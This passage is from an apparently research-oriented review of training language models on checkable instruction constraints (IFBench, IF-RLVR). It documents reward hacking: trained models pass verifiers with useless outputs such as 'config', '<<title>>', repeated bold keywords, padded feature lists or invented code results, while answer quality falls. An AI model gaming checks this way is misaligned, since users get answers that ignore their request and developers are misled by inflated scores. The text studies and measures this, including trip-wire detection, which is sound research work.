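| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 53.7 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
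| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 46.6 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

In all three families, the base model ended up worse on IFEval and better on IFBench. Reasoning is the likely cause, because a model that can draft and count before it answers has a general method for handling unfamiliar constraints. The breakdown by category fits this explanation. The trained Qwen base model met 71.1% of IFBench's sentence constraints and 67.0% of its word constraints, compared with 36.7% and 48.1% for the trained Tülu 3. On format constraints, where planning should matter less, the two were close (68.1% and 64.3%).

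The base models were also trained without a KL penalty and could write up to 10,240 tokens, five times the usual limit in these experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. They were poor general assistants. After this training, the Qwen base model solved only 15.3% of grade-school math problems.

Practice with a different kind of conversation helped too. In the multi-turn version of IFBench, the user makes the request, gets an answer, and then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single-turn prompts, on multi-turn prompts or on a mixture:

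| Training prompts | IFEval, single-turn | IFBench, single-turn | IFBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 54.8 | 72.9 |

The mixture scored 9 points higher than single-turn training on IFBench's single-turn prompts, but 2.5 points lower on IFEval. A developer who chose between these models by IFEval score alone would pick the one that generalises less well.

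### How new are the new constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues describe IFBench's constraints as separate from those used in training. Their lists overlap more than this suggests. At least nine of the 58 test constraints have a close relative in IFTrain, and one is the same constraint:

| Training constraint | Test constraint |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at word *m* of sentence *n* | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
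| Include a palindrome | Include ten palindromes of at least five letters |
| Use no word more than once | Use no word more than N times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

If IFBench's 344 constraints are spread evenly across types, there are about six of each, and the nine related types make up about 53 of the total. Even if the model had failed all of these before training and passed them all afterwards, they would not quite account for the 19-point gain, which amounts to 57 more prompts.

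The results by category are better evidence. Word constraints improved most, from 7.0% to 48.1%, but five of the nine relatives are in that category. The format category contains none of the nine, yet it rose from 35.2% to 64.3%, so the model probably learned something more general there than a list of templates. Its constraints include nesting brackets five levels deep and indenting each line further than the last.

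Even this transfer is between constraints of one kind. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* treats IFEval, IFTrain and IFBench as extensions of one family. Their constraints all require a countable or visible property of the text that a program can check. Users also ask for things that no simple program can check, such as a reassuring tone or an explanation for a ten-year-old.

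### Conditions that no program checks

There is evidence that training on checkable constraints helps with these conditions, and newer evidence that it often does harm.

Dong and colleagues found in 2024 that training with AutoIF raised the average share of FollowBench constraints met by Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B by more than 5 points. FollowBench covers the content, situation and style of an answer as well as its format. The models learned from data they had generated themselves, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger teacher.

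In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues got much worse results with IF-RLVR. They trained Tülu 3 8B after DPO, and Qwen3 1.7B and 4B both with and without reasoning before the answer, for five settings in total. IFBench scores still rose from 27.0 to 44.9 on average, so the training carried over to new checkable constraints about as well as it had for Pyatkin and colleagues.

They then tested the same models on three rubric-based benchmarks, in which a judging model grades each answer against a list of criteria. AdvancedIF uses criteria written by experts. ComplexBench has instructions that combine constraints, for example through conditions ("if the text is in English, then..."). FollowBench is the benchmark on which AutoIF had improved scores. Across nine measures and five model settings, the trained model beat the original in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

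| Measure | Settings that improved, out of 5 | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: answers that meet every criterion | 2 | −0.7 |
| AdvancedIF: criteria met | 2 | −2.8 |
| FollowBench: answers that meet every constraint | 1 | −2.3 |
| FollowBench: constraints met | 3 | −0.4 |
| FollowBench: difficulty levels passed in a row | 2 | −0.07 |
| ComplexBench: word use | 0 | −4.3 |
| ComplexBench: meaning | 0 | −3.9 |
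| ComplexBench: usefulness and factual accuracy | 0 | −6.3 |
| ComplexBench: format and length | 4 | +2.6 |

All the changes are in percentage points except the number of levels passed, which runs from 0 to 5. Some are too small to mean much, so 14 of 45 is a rough count, but the pattern is clearer. The models improved on criteria that resembled the training constraints and lost the most on usefulness and accuracy. The quality of their answers to the request had also fallen (see the next section).

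Reasoning seems to have reduced the damage. Scores improved in 9 of 18 comparisons for the two settings with reasoning, and in 5 of 27 for the three without it. The 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning did best, with gains on every AdvancedIF and FollowBench measure. Larger models might do better, but Yoon and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has a model draft a document with separate constraints for each section, including what the section has to cover. Training on IFTrain barely improved the score on LIFT-Bench and lowered the score on AdvancedIF. Training on the paper's own dataset, in which content requirements make up most of the reward, didn't lower the AdvancedIF score. Goldstein and colleagues have an interest in showing that their dataset is better, but the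 drop they found on AdvancedIF agrees with the average decline Yoon and colleagues found.

### Why AutoIF and IF-RLVR differ

A plausible explanation is AutoIF's quality rating, which removed many constraints that conflicted with their requests. IF-RLVR has no such filter, and three of IFTrain's 29 constraints even tell the model to copy text without answering or following it. A model trained on enough of these prompts may learn to treat the request as optional.

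Filtering can't be the whole explanation, though. Dong and colleagues raised Qwen2-7B's FollowBench score by 1.7 points without any filters and by 4.3 points with all of them.

The amount of optimisation also differs greatly. AutoIF's data from Qwen2-72B came to about 14,000 examples and pairs. Yoon and colleagues used 95,373 prompts, sampled eight answers to each, and went through the set four times in most settings. In those settings the model produced about three million scored answers, and each was a chance to find an easier way to pass.

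The starting models could also matter. AutoIF's smaller models were base models, and they were fine-tuned on complete answers that someone might want to read. The models in the newer experiments were already capable assistants, so they had more existing ability to lose. This doesn't explain AutoIF's gains on the 70-billion-parameter models, which were also already assistants.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but Yoon and colleagues show that the constraints are not the main problem. When they trained the same models on the same prompts with a reward that also took the request into account, the trained models beat the originals in 40 of the 45 comparisons. Practice on checkable constraints can therefore help with other kinds of instruction, as long as the reward doesn't also favor responses that neglect the request.

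### Where IFBench stands in late 2026

IFBench scores have risen a long way since 2025. Ai2 (2026), the institute that published the benchmark, listed these scores in May, as measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis:

| Developer | Models | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 | 81.3–82.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 77.1–78.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 73.9–75.9 |
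| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 54.3–58.6 |

In the same post, Ai2 presented IFBench as unsaturated, meaning that its scores still separated the best models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its main index "due to saturation", though it said it would keep running the test on new models. The top scores have hardly changed since. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page in late 2026, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. All three models had been released by mid-June.

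IFBench scores depend much more on who made the model than on how capable it is. Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's general index but scored about 20 points lower on IFBench. Google's small Flash-Lite model did as well on IFBench as its much larger Pro model. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that this kind of instruction following overlaps little with the skills most laboratories train for, and rarely improves as a by-product of training on code or tools.

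If general ability doesn't explain the scores, training choices probably do. Some developers may have trained heavily on checkable constraints, and others may have given the request more weight when it conflicted with a constraint. IFBench's constraints and the code that checks them have been public since 2025, so a developer could easily write training constraints as close to them as IFTrain's are. A high score could reflect practice on similar constraints, even if the developer never used the test prompts.

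Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, allows a more direct check. Its developers trained the model on a wide range of constraints, including length limits, required words and alphabetical order, with programs as judges where possible. They then compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 69 | 50 |
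| AdvancedIF, criteria met | 85 | 86 |
| MultiChallenge, long conversations | 53 | 57 |

MAI-Thinking-1 led by 19 points on IFBench but had no lead on AdvancedIF or MultiChallenge. Microsoft AI also had people compare the two models on 1,276 everyday tasks, and the raters found no difference in instruction following beyond the margin of error. Many everyday tasks contain no strict constraints, so the raters may have had little chance to notice MAI-Thinking-1's advantage. That explanation fits the AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge results less well, because those tests were built to measure instruction following.

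Some of Goldstein and colleagues' tasks have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole document, as IFBench does, but they also include requirements about content. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.72, although the earlier Opus 4.7 had been at least 17 points behind GPT-5.5 on IFBench. Opus 4.8 may be better than Opus 4.7, or much of the difference on IFBench may have been specific to the kind of constraint it uses.

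The rise from below 50% to above 80% therefore shows that models have become much better at checkable constraints, including many hard ones, but it doesn't show that they would do equally well on 58 constraints written today. To find out, a developer would need to write new constraints after training had finished and keep them private, because others could train on them if they were published.

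## What does the model learn when the verifier checks only the constraint?

Testing a model on new constraints would show whether it can follow only the ones it practised. The test wouldn't reveal a second form of overfitting, in which the model meets the constraint, familiar or not, but neglects the request. IFBench counts such an answer as a success.

For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" to the five-number prompt. Yoon and colleagues had three leading models rate how well this answered the request, and the ratings averaged 2.00 out of 10. DeepSeek's answer to the request alone averaged 9.33, so the task was well within its ability.

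Long responses can also be false positives. Pyatkin and colleagues show one model's answer to a word problem that asks how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximize daily profit. A few lines of algebra give a cut of 19.6 yuan and a profit of 10,404 yuan. The constraints required at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the five keywords in bold over and over.

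Other shortcuts come from the wording of the constraint. Guo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A model can return exactly `<<title>>`, and a program that looks for the brackets will accept it. Their own training runs produced many answers of this kind. One prompt asked whether a review of a closed restaurant was positive or negative. It also required capital letters, at least two italicised parts and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The model replied:

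`IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY`

### Higher scores, worse answers

Such examples don't show how common the problem is. The best measurements come from the five IF-RLVR runs by Yoon and colleagues, who rated the quality of the answers as well as checking whether they met the constraints. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while the average quality rating from GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings.

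The figures for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show how its answers changed:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Average length in tokens | 485 | 152 |

In one of their examples, the user wants definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model wrote a sentence about each form but left out the markers, so it failed the check. Its answer got a quality rating of 5. After training, it wrote the markers and the four names with no definitions, which passed the check but got a quality rating of 1.

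Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2025. They had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts as responses to the request alone, and on both tests it gave higher ratings to the model from before training. They also ran their trained Tülu 3 model on general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, chat responses | 33.5 | 21.3 |
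| GSM8K, grade-school math | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH, reasoning | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model kept nearly all of its knowledge and problem-solving ability. It lost far more on AlpacaEval, whose requests are open-ended and mostly lack the kind of constraint it had practised. The change in how it answers therefore seems to carry over to ordinary requests, just as its skill with constraints carries over to IFBench.

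### Released models show a similar pattern

The five runs used small models and trained on nothing but constraints. Commercial developers mix in many other tasks, which might prevent the problem.

Yoon and colleagues compared current frontier models. All of them answered requests well without a constraint, and quality fell when one was added. The models with the highest constraint satisfaction generally lost the most quality. This could partly explain why IFBench scores depend so much on the developer. But it is only a correlation among models that differ in size, data and training methods, and the developers don't publish enough to isolate the effect of the verifier.

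The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of its open OLMo 3 family from before and after reinforcement learning, which allows a closer comparison. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but produced lower-quality responses than the DPO checkpoint it started from.

The verifier may not be the only cause of the decline in quality. The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) describes reinforcement learning for the Instruct model that covered general chat, math and code. The developers wanted to avoid overly long answers, and they chose the final checkpoint by average benchmark performance, answer length and an informal "vibe test". Some of the lost quality may therefore reflect a deliberate choice of shorter answers. Even so, training on a mixture of tasks and having people look at the outputs didn't prevent the decline.

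### The factor missing from the reward

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say what the verifier leaves out. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. Yoon and colleagues show that the probability of this answer from an ideal model is proportional to the product of two factors:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid y, x) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(c \mid y, x)$ is the probability that the answer meets the constraints. The factor $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of giving this answer to the request alone. Bayes' rule also divides the product by $p(c \mid x)$, but this number is the same for every answer and doesn't affect how answers compare. In logarithms:

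$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The verifier's reward stands in for only the first factor. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the first factor is 1 for every answer that passes, so only the second factor distinguishes a good passing answer from a useless one. For the request "Explain how photosynthesis works", a full explanation with five numbers and a bare "0 1 2 3 4" tie on the first factor, but hardly anyone would answer with just the numbers.

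To estimate the missing term, Yoon and colleagues give the original model only the request and compute the average log-probability it assigns to each token of an answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, this average fell from −1.50 before IF-RLVR to −5.91 after, which corresponds to a drop in the geometric mean token probability from about 22% to 0.3%. The average also fell in the OLMo 3 pairs.

Bayes' rule uses $p(y \mid x)$, the product of all the token probabilities, which shrinks as answers get longer. Averaging over tokens is a separate choice. A 300-token explanation with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token has a total of −450. A ten-token reply with an average of −6 has a total of −60, so it is far more probable than that particular explanation. Explanations can still have most of the probability overall because there are so many of them. A model that samples from the ideal distribution would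 therefore usually explain photosynthesis, while a search for the single most probable answer could return the bare list. The formula shows what information the reward lacks, but likelihood is not itself a measure of quality.

The KL penalty only partly restores this information. It compares the policy with the reference model's answers to the full prompt, including the constraints, and the reference model may already give some curt replies to that prompt. The penalty was also very weak in these runs (β = 0.001).

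The problem doesn't depend on GRPO either. *p1* (2026), a paper on prompt optimisation, used IFBench scores to improve the system prompt and left the model unchanged. The resulting prompt for Qwen3-4B describes the model as a precision instruction-following engine and includes the line "Do not add explanations, opinions, or deviations", which directly conflicts with any user request for an explanation.

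### Why weaknesses suffer most

IFBench's word-level constraints restrict which words the model may use and how often. In the five runs, the original models were weakest on these constraints, and IF-RLVR improved constraint satisfaction the most on them. Response quality also fell the most on these constraints, and answers became much shorter.

Suppose a model gives a full 300-word answer 95% of the time and a curt 20-word reply the other 5%. For simplicity, assume each word has the same chance of breaking the constraint, independently of the others.

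| Chance that a word breaks the constraint | Full answers that pass | Curt replies that pass | Overall pass rate | Share of passes that are curt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 98% | 75% | 7% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 67% | 3.6% | 94% |

The accepted answers look much like the model's usual ones with the easy constraint, but almost all of them are curt with the hard constraint, although curt replies are rare overall. GRPO also reinforces rare passes most strongly, and with the hard constraint those are nearly always curt.

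Shortcuts are a serious problem for a method that concentrates on the model's weaknesses. As the model masters the easy constraints, training depends increasingly on the hard ones, where shortcuts are most likely to be the only answers that pass. Using fresh answers shifts more of the training towards these shortcuts, although old answers would contain the same ones.

Other constraints encourage different shortcuts. A longer text more easily meets a minimum length or a required number of keywords, which probably explains the bold keywords in the flower-shop answer. In one sample output from Goldstein and colleagues, the model had to answer a counting problem, whose first part has the solution 1,771, using quotation marks nested at least three levels deep. It filled its answer with quoted numbers that climbed to 427 and received the full reward.

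### Does a hard constraint have to cost quality?

Some of the decline has an innocent explanation. A constraint can make a good answer harder to write, so a model's answers may get worse in other ways when it starts to obey the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, and even the best such recipe would be awkward to read. They manually checked IFBench's prompts for outright conflicts, so the benchmark still includes prompts where the constraint makes the request harder to answer well.

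This loss of quality looks larger than it is because the judge rates the text only as an answer to the request, without considering the constraint. If the constraint requires every third word to be in French, an answer that follows it will look strange to the judge.

A fairer test uses prompts on which the model passed the check both before and after training. The original model could already meet those constraints, so passing did not require lower quality. Yoon and colleagues found that quality on these prompts still fell by an average of 1.26 points, compared with 2.05 on prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards.

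One of the prompts that passed both times asks what a Python function does and allows no word to appear more than five times. The original model explained the function in three sentences, met the constraint and got a rating of 7. After IF-RLVR, the model's whole answer was "config", which also met the constraint but got a rating of 1.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate for the remaining prompts, where answers failed the check after training. About 45% of answers passed, and the losses on those prompts account for only 0.7 to 0.8 points of the total decline of 1.55. The answers to the other 55% must therefore have become worse by about 1.4 or 1.5 points on average, even though they still didn't meet the constraint.

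The ideal update discussed earlier multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a prompt by the same factor. Passing answers should therefore be about as good after training as before, so this update wouldn't cause the loss of 1.26 points. But real training adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts. A likely explanation for the loss is that the model learned to be brief on prompts where brevity helped it pass, and then became brief everywhere.

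Some loss of quality is probably unavoidable when constraints are hard. With a reward that also took the request into account, quality hardly changed on prompts that passed both before and after training (+0.01) and fell by only 0.28 on newly passed ones. But constraint satisfaction rose by only 7.66 points, compared with 17.95 when the reward checked only the constraint. The newly passed prompts may have been the easier ones, so meeting the harder constraints could lower quality by more than 0.28.

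### Do the judges simply reward length?

Answers became much shorter, and language models used as judges are known to favour long ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, though the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that a doubling in the length of medical answers was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher on one dataset and up to 1.23 higher on another.

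This could account for some or all of the drop in quality. Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from 485 to 152 tokens, or about 1.7 halvings. If each halving lowers the score by 0.59 points, the shorter length would explain about one point of the 1.82-point drop. At 1.23 points per halving, it would explain all of it. The comparison is crude because the studies use different rubrics, but the objection still needs a proper answer.

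These associations mix the effect of length with that of content, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. All five judges could identify the more complete answer when the other had been cut. Claude came closest to judging quality regardless of length. It chose the complete answer 96% of the time and slightly preferred the original to the padded version.

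One of Yoon and colleagues' experiments provides a more direct test because it made answers longer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus for answers to which the original model assigned high probability, given the request alone. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the model learned to produce it, and its answers grew to an average of 1,677 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol rated their quality at 1.91, lower than the 2.16 it gave the short answers from ordinary IF-RLVR.

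So length alone doesn't earn a high rating. The judge could still favour the longer of two sensible answers, especially since it is instructed to check whether the response covers the topic "thoroughly, with sufficient detail". The ratings therefore probably overstate the harm for a user who wants a brief reply. But even a reader who doesn't care about detail can see what is wrong with "config".

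The current version of AlpacaEval has a length-controlled win rate. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) explains that AlpacaEval's designers introduced it to offset the bias toward longer answers. If the fall from 33.5 to 21.3 is in this measure, shorter answers are unlikely to explain most of it.

Judges can also be too lenient, which would hide some of the harm. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) reports that a language-model judge missed many bad answers when it supplied part of the training reward, and that models learned to exploit it. Models trained only on program-checked constraints consistently did better than models trained on a mixture of program-checked and judged constraints. This is a reason not to assume that a judge's rating is correct, but the result only compares two kinds of reward and doesn't show that program-checked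 training preserves quality.

### Trip wires

Another way to detect reward hacking is to look for specific shortcuts with a program, so that no judge has to rate the answer. Guo and colleagues call their version of this "trip wires". They wrote a set of trap prompts that invite a shortcut, and listed for each one the patterns that would give the shortcut away. The patterns are of four types:

| Type | What the model does |
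|---|---|
| Format marker | Copies a placeholder such as `<<title>>` or `[name]` in place of real content |
| List format | Writes dummy list entries |
| Repetition | Reaches a required count by repeating something, as in "p p p" |
| Structural delimiter | Copies section markers without writing the sections |

The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the answer matches at least one pattern:

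$$\text{hack rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{d \in D_i} d(y_i)$$

$N$ is the number of trap prompts, $y_i$ is the model's answer to prompt $i$, and $D_i$ is the list of patterns for that prompt. Each $d$ is 1 if its pattern matches the answer and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if any pattern matches, and an answer that matches several patterns counts only once.

The trap prompts are not used to compute the reward. If they were, the model could learn to avoid the listed patterns and find other shortcuts, and the hack rate would fall without any real improvement.

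Guo and colleagues tracked how often the model took a listed shortcut on the trap prompts during training for six versions of their recipe, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When scripts alone supplied the reward, this rate peaked at 0.6574. Adding criteria that a language model judged, such as writing style, lowered the rate slightly. Without a separate check of the user's intent, the rate stayed high even with a KL penalty.

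Guo and colleagues report that the hack rate fell from 14.53% to 7.60% with the intent check. The first figure is far below the scripts-only peak, so it may be the model's rate before training. A version without the intent check had a high hack rate but scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with the full recipe. Choosing between the models by IFEval score would have meant picking the one that took more shortcuts.

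The trap prompts are meant to provoke shortcuts, so a hack rate of 0.6574 doesn't mean that two thirds of everyday answers would be useless. The patterns also miss many shortcuts, such as "config" and "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which fit none of the four types. Copying a placeholder isn't always wrong, since some IFEval-style constraints ask for placeholders "such as [author]". The hack rate is therefore most useful for comparing versions of the same model or following one model through training.

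Answer length is a cruder warning sign, but it works on any prompt. While training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, Goldstein and colleagues measured it every ten steps on 200 answers to held-out prompts. An answer earned a reward of 1.0 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise.

| Training step | Median length in words | Answers under 30 words that scored at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 114 | – |
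| 180 | 28.5 | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 | 38% |

By step 180, the IFBench score had risen by 16 points and the training reward had levelled off at its maximum. Some answers at this stage contained only the words or symbols that the constraint required. Over the next 210 steps, the answers kept getting shorter, and empty section headings and long repetitions of a single phrase began to appear.

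## Do repeated rounds amplify the verifier's errors or only inherit them?

Goldstein and colleagues' model kept shortening its answers for 210 steps after its training reward had levelled off. Most models give a few curt answers before any such training. Training may only have kept the curt answers that already passed the verifier, or it may have increased their share of all passing answers. If it only kept them, a developer could estimate the eventual damage by examining the starting model.

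*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites recent research on both sides. Three of the studies it cites support the view that repeated rounds only inherit the verifier's errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate random errors in the verifier did little lasting harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that most of the mistakes a trained model got past its verifier were ones the model already made before training.

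Other papers support the view that repeated rounds amplify the verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) shows that a single consistent error can ruin a training run. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports that a model started to exploit its verifier halfway through training.

### What an ideal update inherits

Suppose 4% of a model's answers to the photosynthesis prompt are good explanations with exactly five numbers. Another 1% pass the check without explaining anything, and the remaining 95% fail. As explained earlier, the ideal update keeps the passing answers in their original proportions.

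With β at 1 and a new reference model each round, the odds of passing compound as described earlier, and the answers change like this:

| Rounds completed | Correct answers | False positives | False positives among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 41% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% | 20% |

After five rounds, 89% of answers pass and a fifth of those are still false positives, so the model has inherited the verifier's errors without amplifying them. But false positives now make up 18% of all answers, up from 1%, and some of the answers they replaced may have been more useful to the user, such as a good explanation with six numbers. Repeated rounds can therefore do a lot of harm even when they only inherit the verifier's errors.

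Li, Pandey and Chen show that the mix stays the same for any positive β, and for any update that multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO is such an update, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the mix either.

The mix stays constant for each prompt, but not for a whole dataset. In the earlier example, curt replies made up 7% of the passing answers under an easy constraint and 94% under a hard one. At first, most passing answers come from the easy prompt, and about 10% of all passing answers are curt. If training brings both pass rates close to 100%, the two prompts contribute equally and the curt share rises to about 50%. A developer who tracked only the overall share would see a fivefold increase, although neither prompt's mix had changed.

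### Random errors and repeated errors

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random verifier errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and the answer itself. A model can therefore learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors.

Plesner and colleagues tested random errors while training Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Each time a prompt came up, they inverted all the test results for the model's group of answers with a fixed probability. Without errors, the model scored 0.890 late in training. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, lost two points with 30%, and did much worse with 40% or more. These are small experiments, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

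Inverting a group's rewards flips the sign of all its advantages. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At $p = 20\%$, the average still has the correct sign and 60% of its correct size.

Rad and colleagues give a more general condition. They use Youden's index, $J$, which is the share of good answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.6. If $b$ is the probability of a bad answer, GRPO in their simplified model changes it at the rate

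$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, and a lower $J$ only makes this take longer. If $J$ is negative, they take over. Coding experiments with artificial noise showed the same change of direction at zero.

This reassurance doesn't apply to a reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes every time. Suppose the digit counter accepts all good answers and only 1% of the bad answers the model currently writes, so its $J$ is 0.99. If the model later gives only good answers and this one reply, all its bad answers pass, $J$ falls to zero and learning stops. The error rate rises without any change to the verifier because it also depends on what the model writes. Rad and colleagues allow for such drift and note that their equation gives only the direction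 of learning at each moment.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differ in both how often they err and what kinds of errors they make. Still, the smaller judge's result is a reason not to apply the 20% figure to real verifiers.

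The best evidence that repeated rounds only inherit the verifier's errors comes from a study where those errors were real and persistent. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks, using either the usual tests, about three per task, or a stronger set of about 105 per task. Some wrong programs pass the usual tests every time. Zhang did five training runs with each set of tests, each for 400 steps and without a KL penalty to limit shifts in the mix of programs the model writes.

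About the same share of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests in the first quarter of training (14.5%) as in the last (15.2%), and the share didn't grow in a longer run of 800 steps either. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs in fresh samples. Of the 11 most persistent errors, 9 were at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among those accepted after training. On new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weaker tests.

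Zhang examined all 2,821 of these false positives and confirmed that only about 48% were wrong programs. Many of the rest came from errors in the stronger tests. The models were small, but this is good evidence that an error can persist without growing.

### Shortcuts that work on every prompt

A wrong program that passes the tests for one task rarely helps with another. But some shortcuts work on every task, and results are much worse with those.

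Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as "332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756". They altered an otherwise exact verifier so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word, which resembles a keyword constraint that ignores the rest of the text. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their true score fell almost to zero.

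Both words earned the same reward, but the models wrote different things with them. They could write "Certainly" and still do careful arithmetic, whereas with the other word they pretended to run code instead of doing the arithmetic. In the same setting, random errors only delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

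The formula with Youden's index, $J$, can't predict the collapse, because this verifier accepted every correct answer and $J$ could therefore fall to zero but never below it. The overall error rate doesn't reliably predict collapse either. In another test, accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the error rate was strictly higher.

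Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several flawed verifiers on a task where they could compute the true score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that mattered. The model started at 0.731 and trained for 150 steps with each verifier:

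| What the verifier rewards | Verifier's own score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact set of relevant features | – | 0.871 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.940 | 0.667 |

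Training with the last two verifiers led the model to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features when only three mattered. Padding works on every prompt, just as repeating a keyword satisfies any constraint that sets only a minimum. The harm from the last verifier appeared in all ten replication runs. It varied a lot in size but was clearly larger than the noise in seven of them.

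The verifier that checked only the decision missed the most, but it did less harm than the two that encouraged padding. Nearly every answer passed it from early in training, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. A constraint that the model already satisfies every time is similarly harmless, because it never produces groups where some answers pass and others fail. Harder constraints keep producing such groups, so the model has more time to learn a shortcut.

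Helff and colleagues studied a shortcut that models found for themselves. In their logic tasks, the model gets descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the task, so a bare list of the eastbound trains also passes. A stricter verifier renames the trains first, so a real rule still passes but the list fails.

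They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO once with each verifier. In the run with the weaker verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250 and then separated, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

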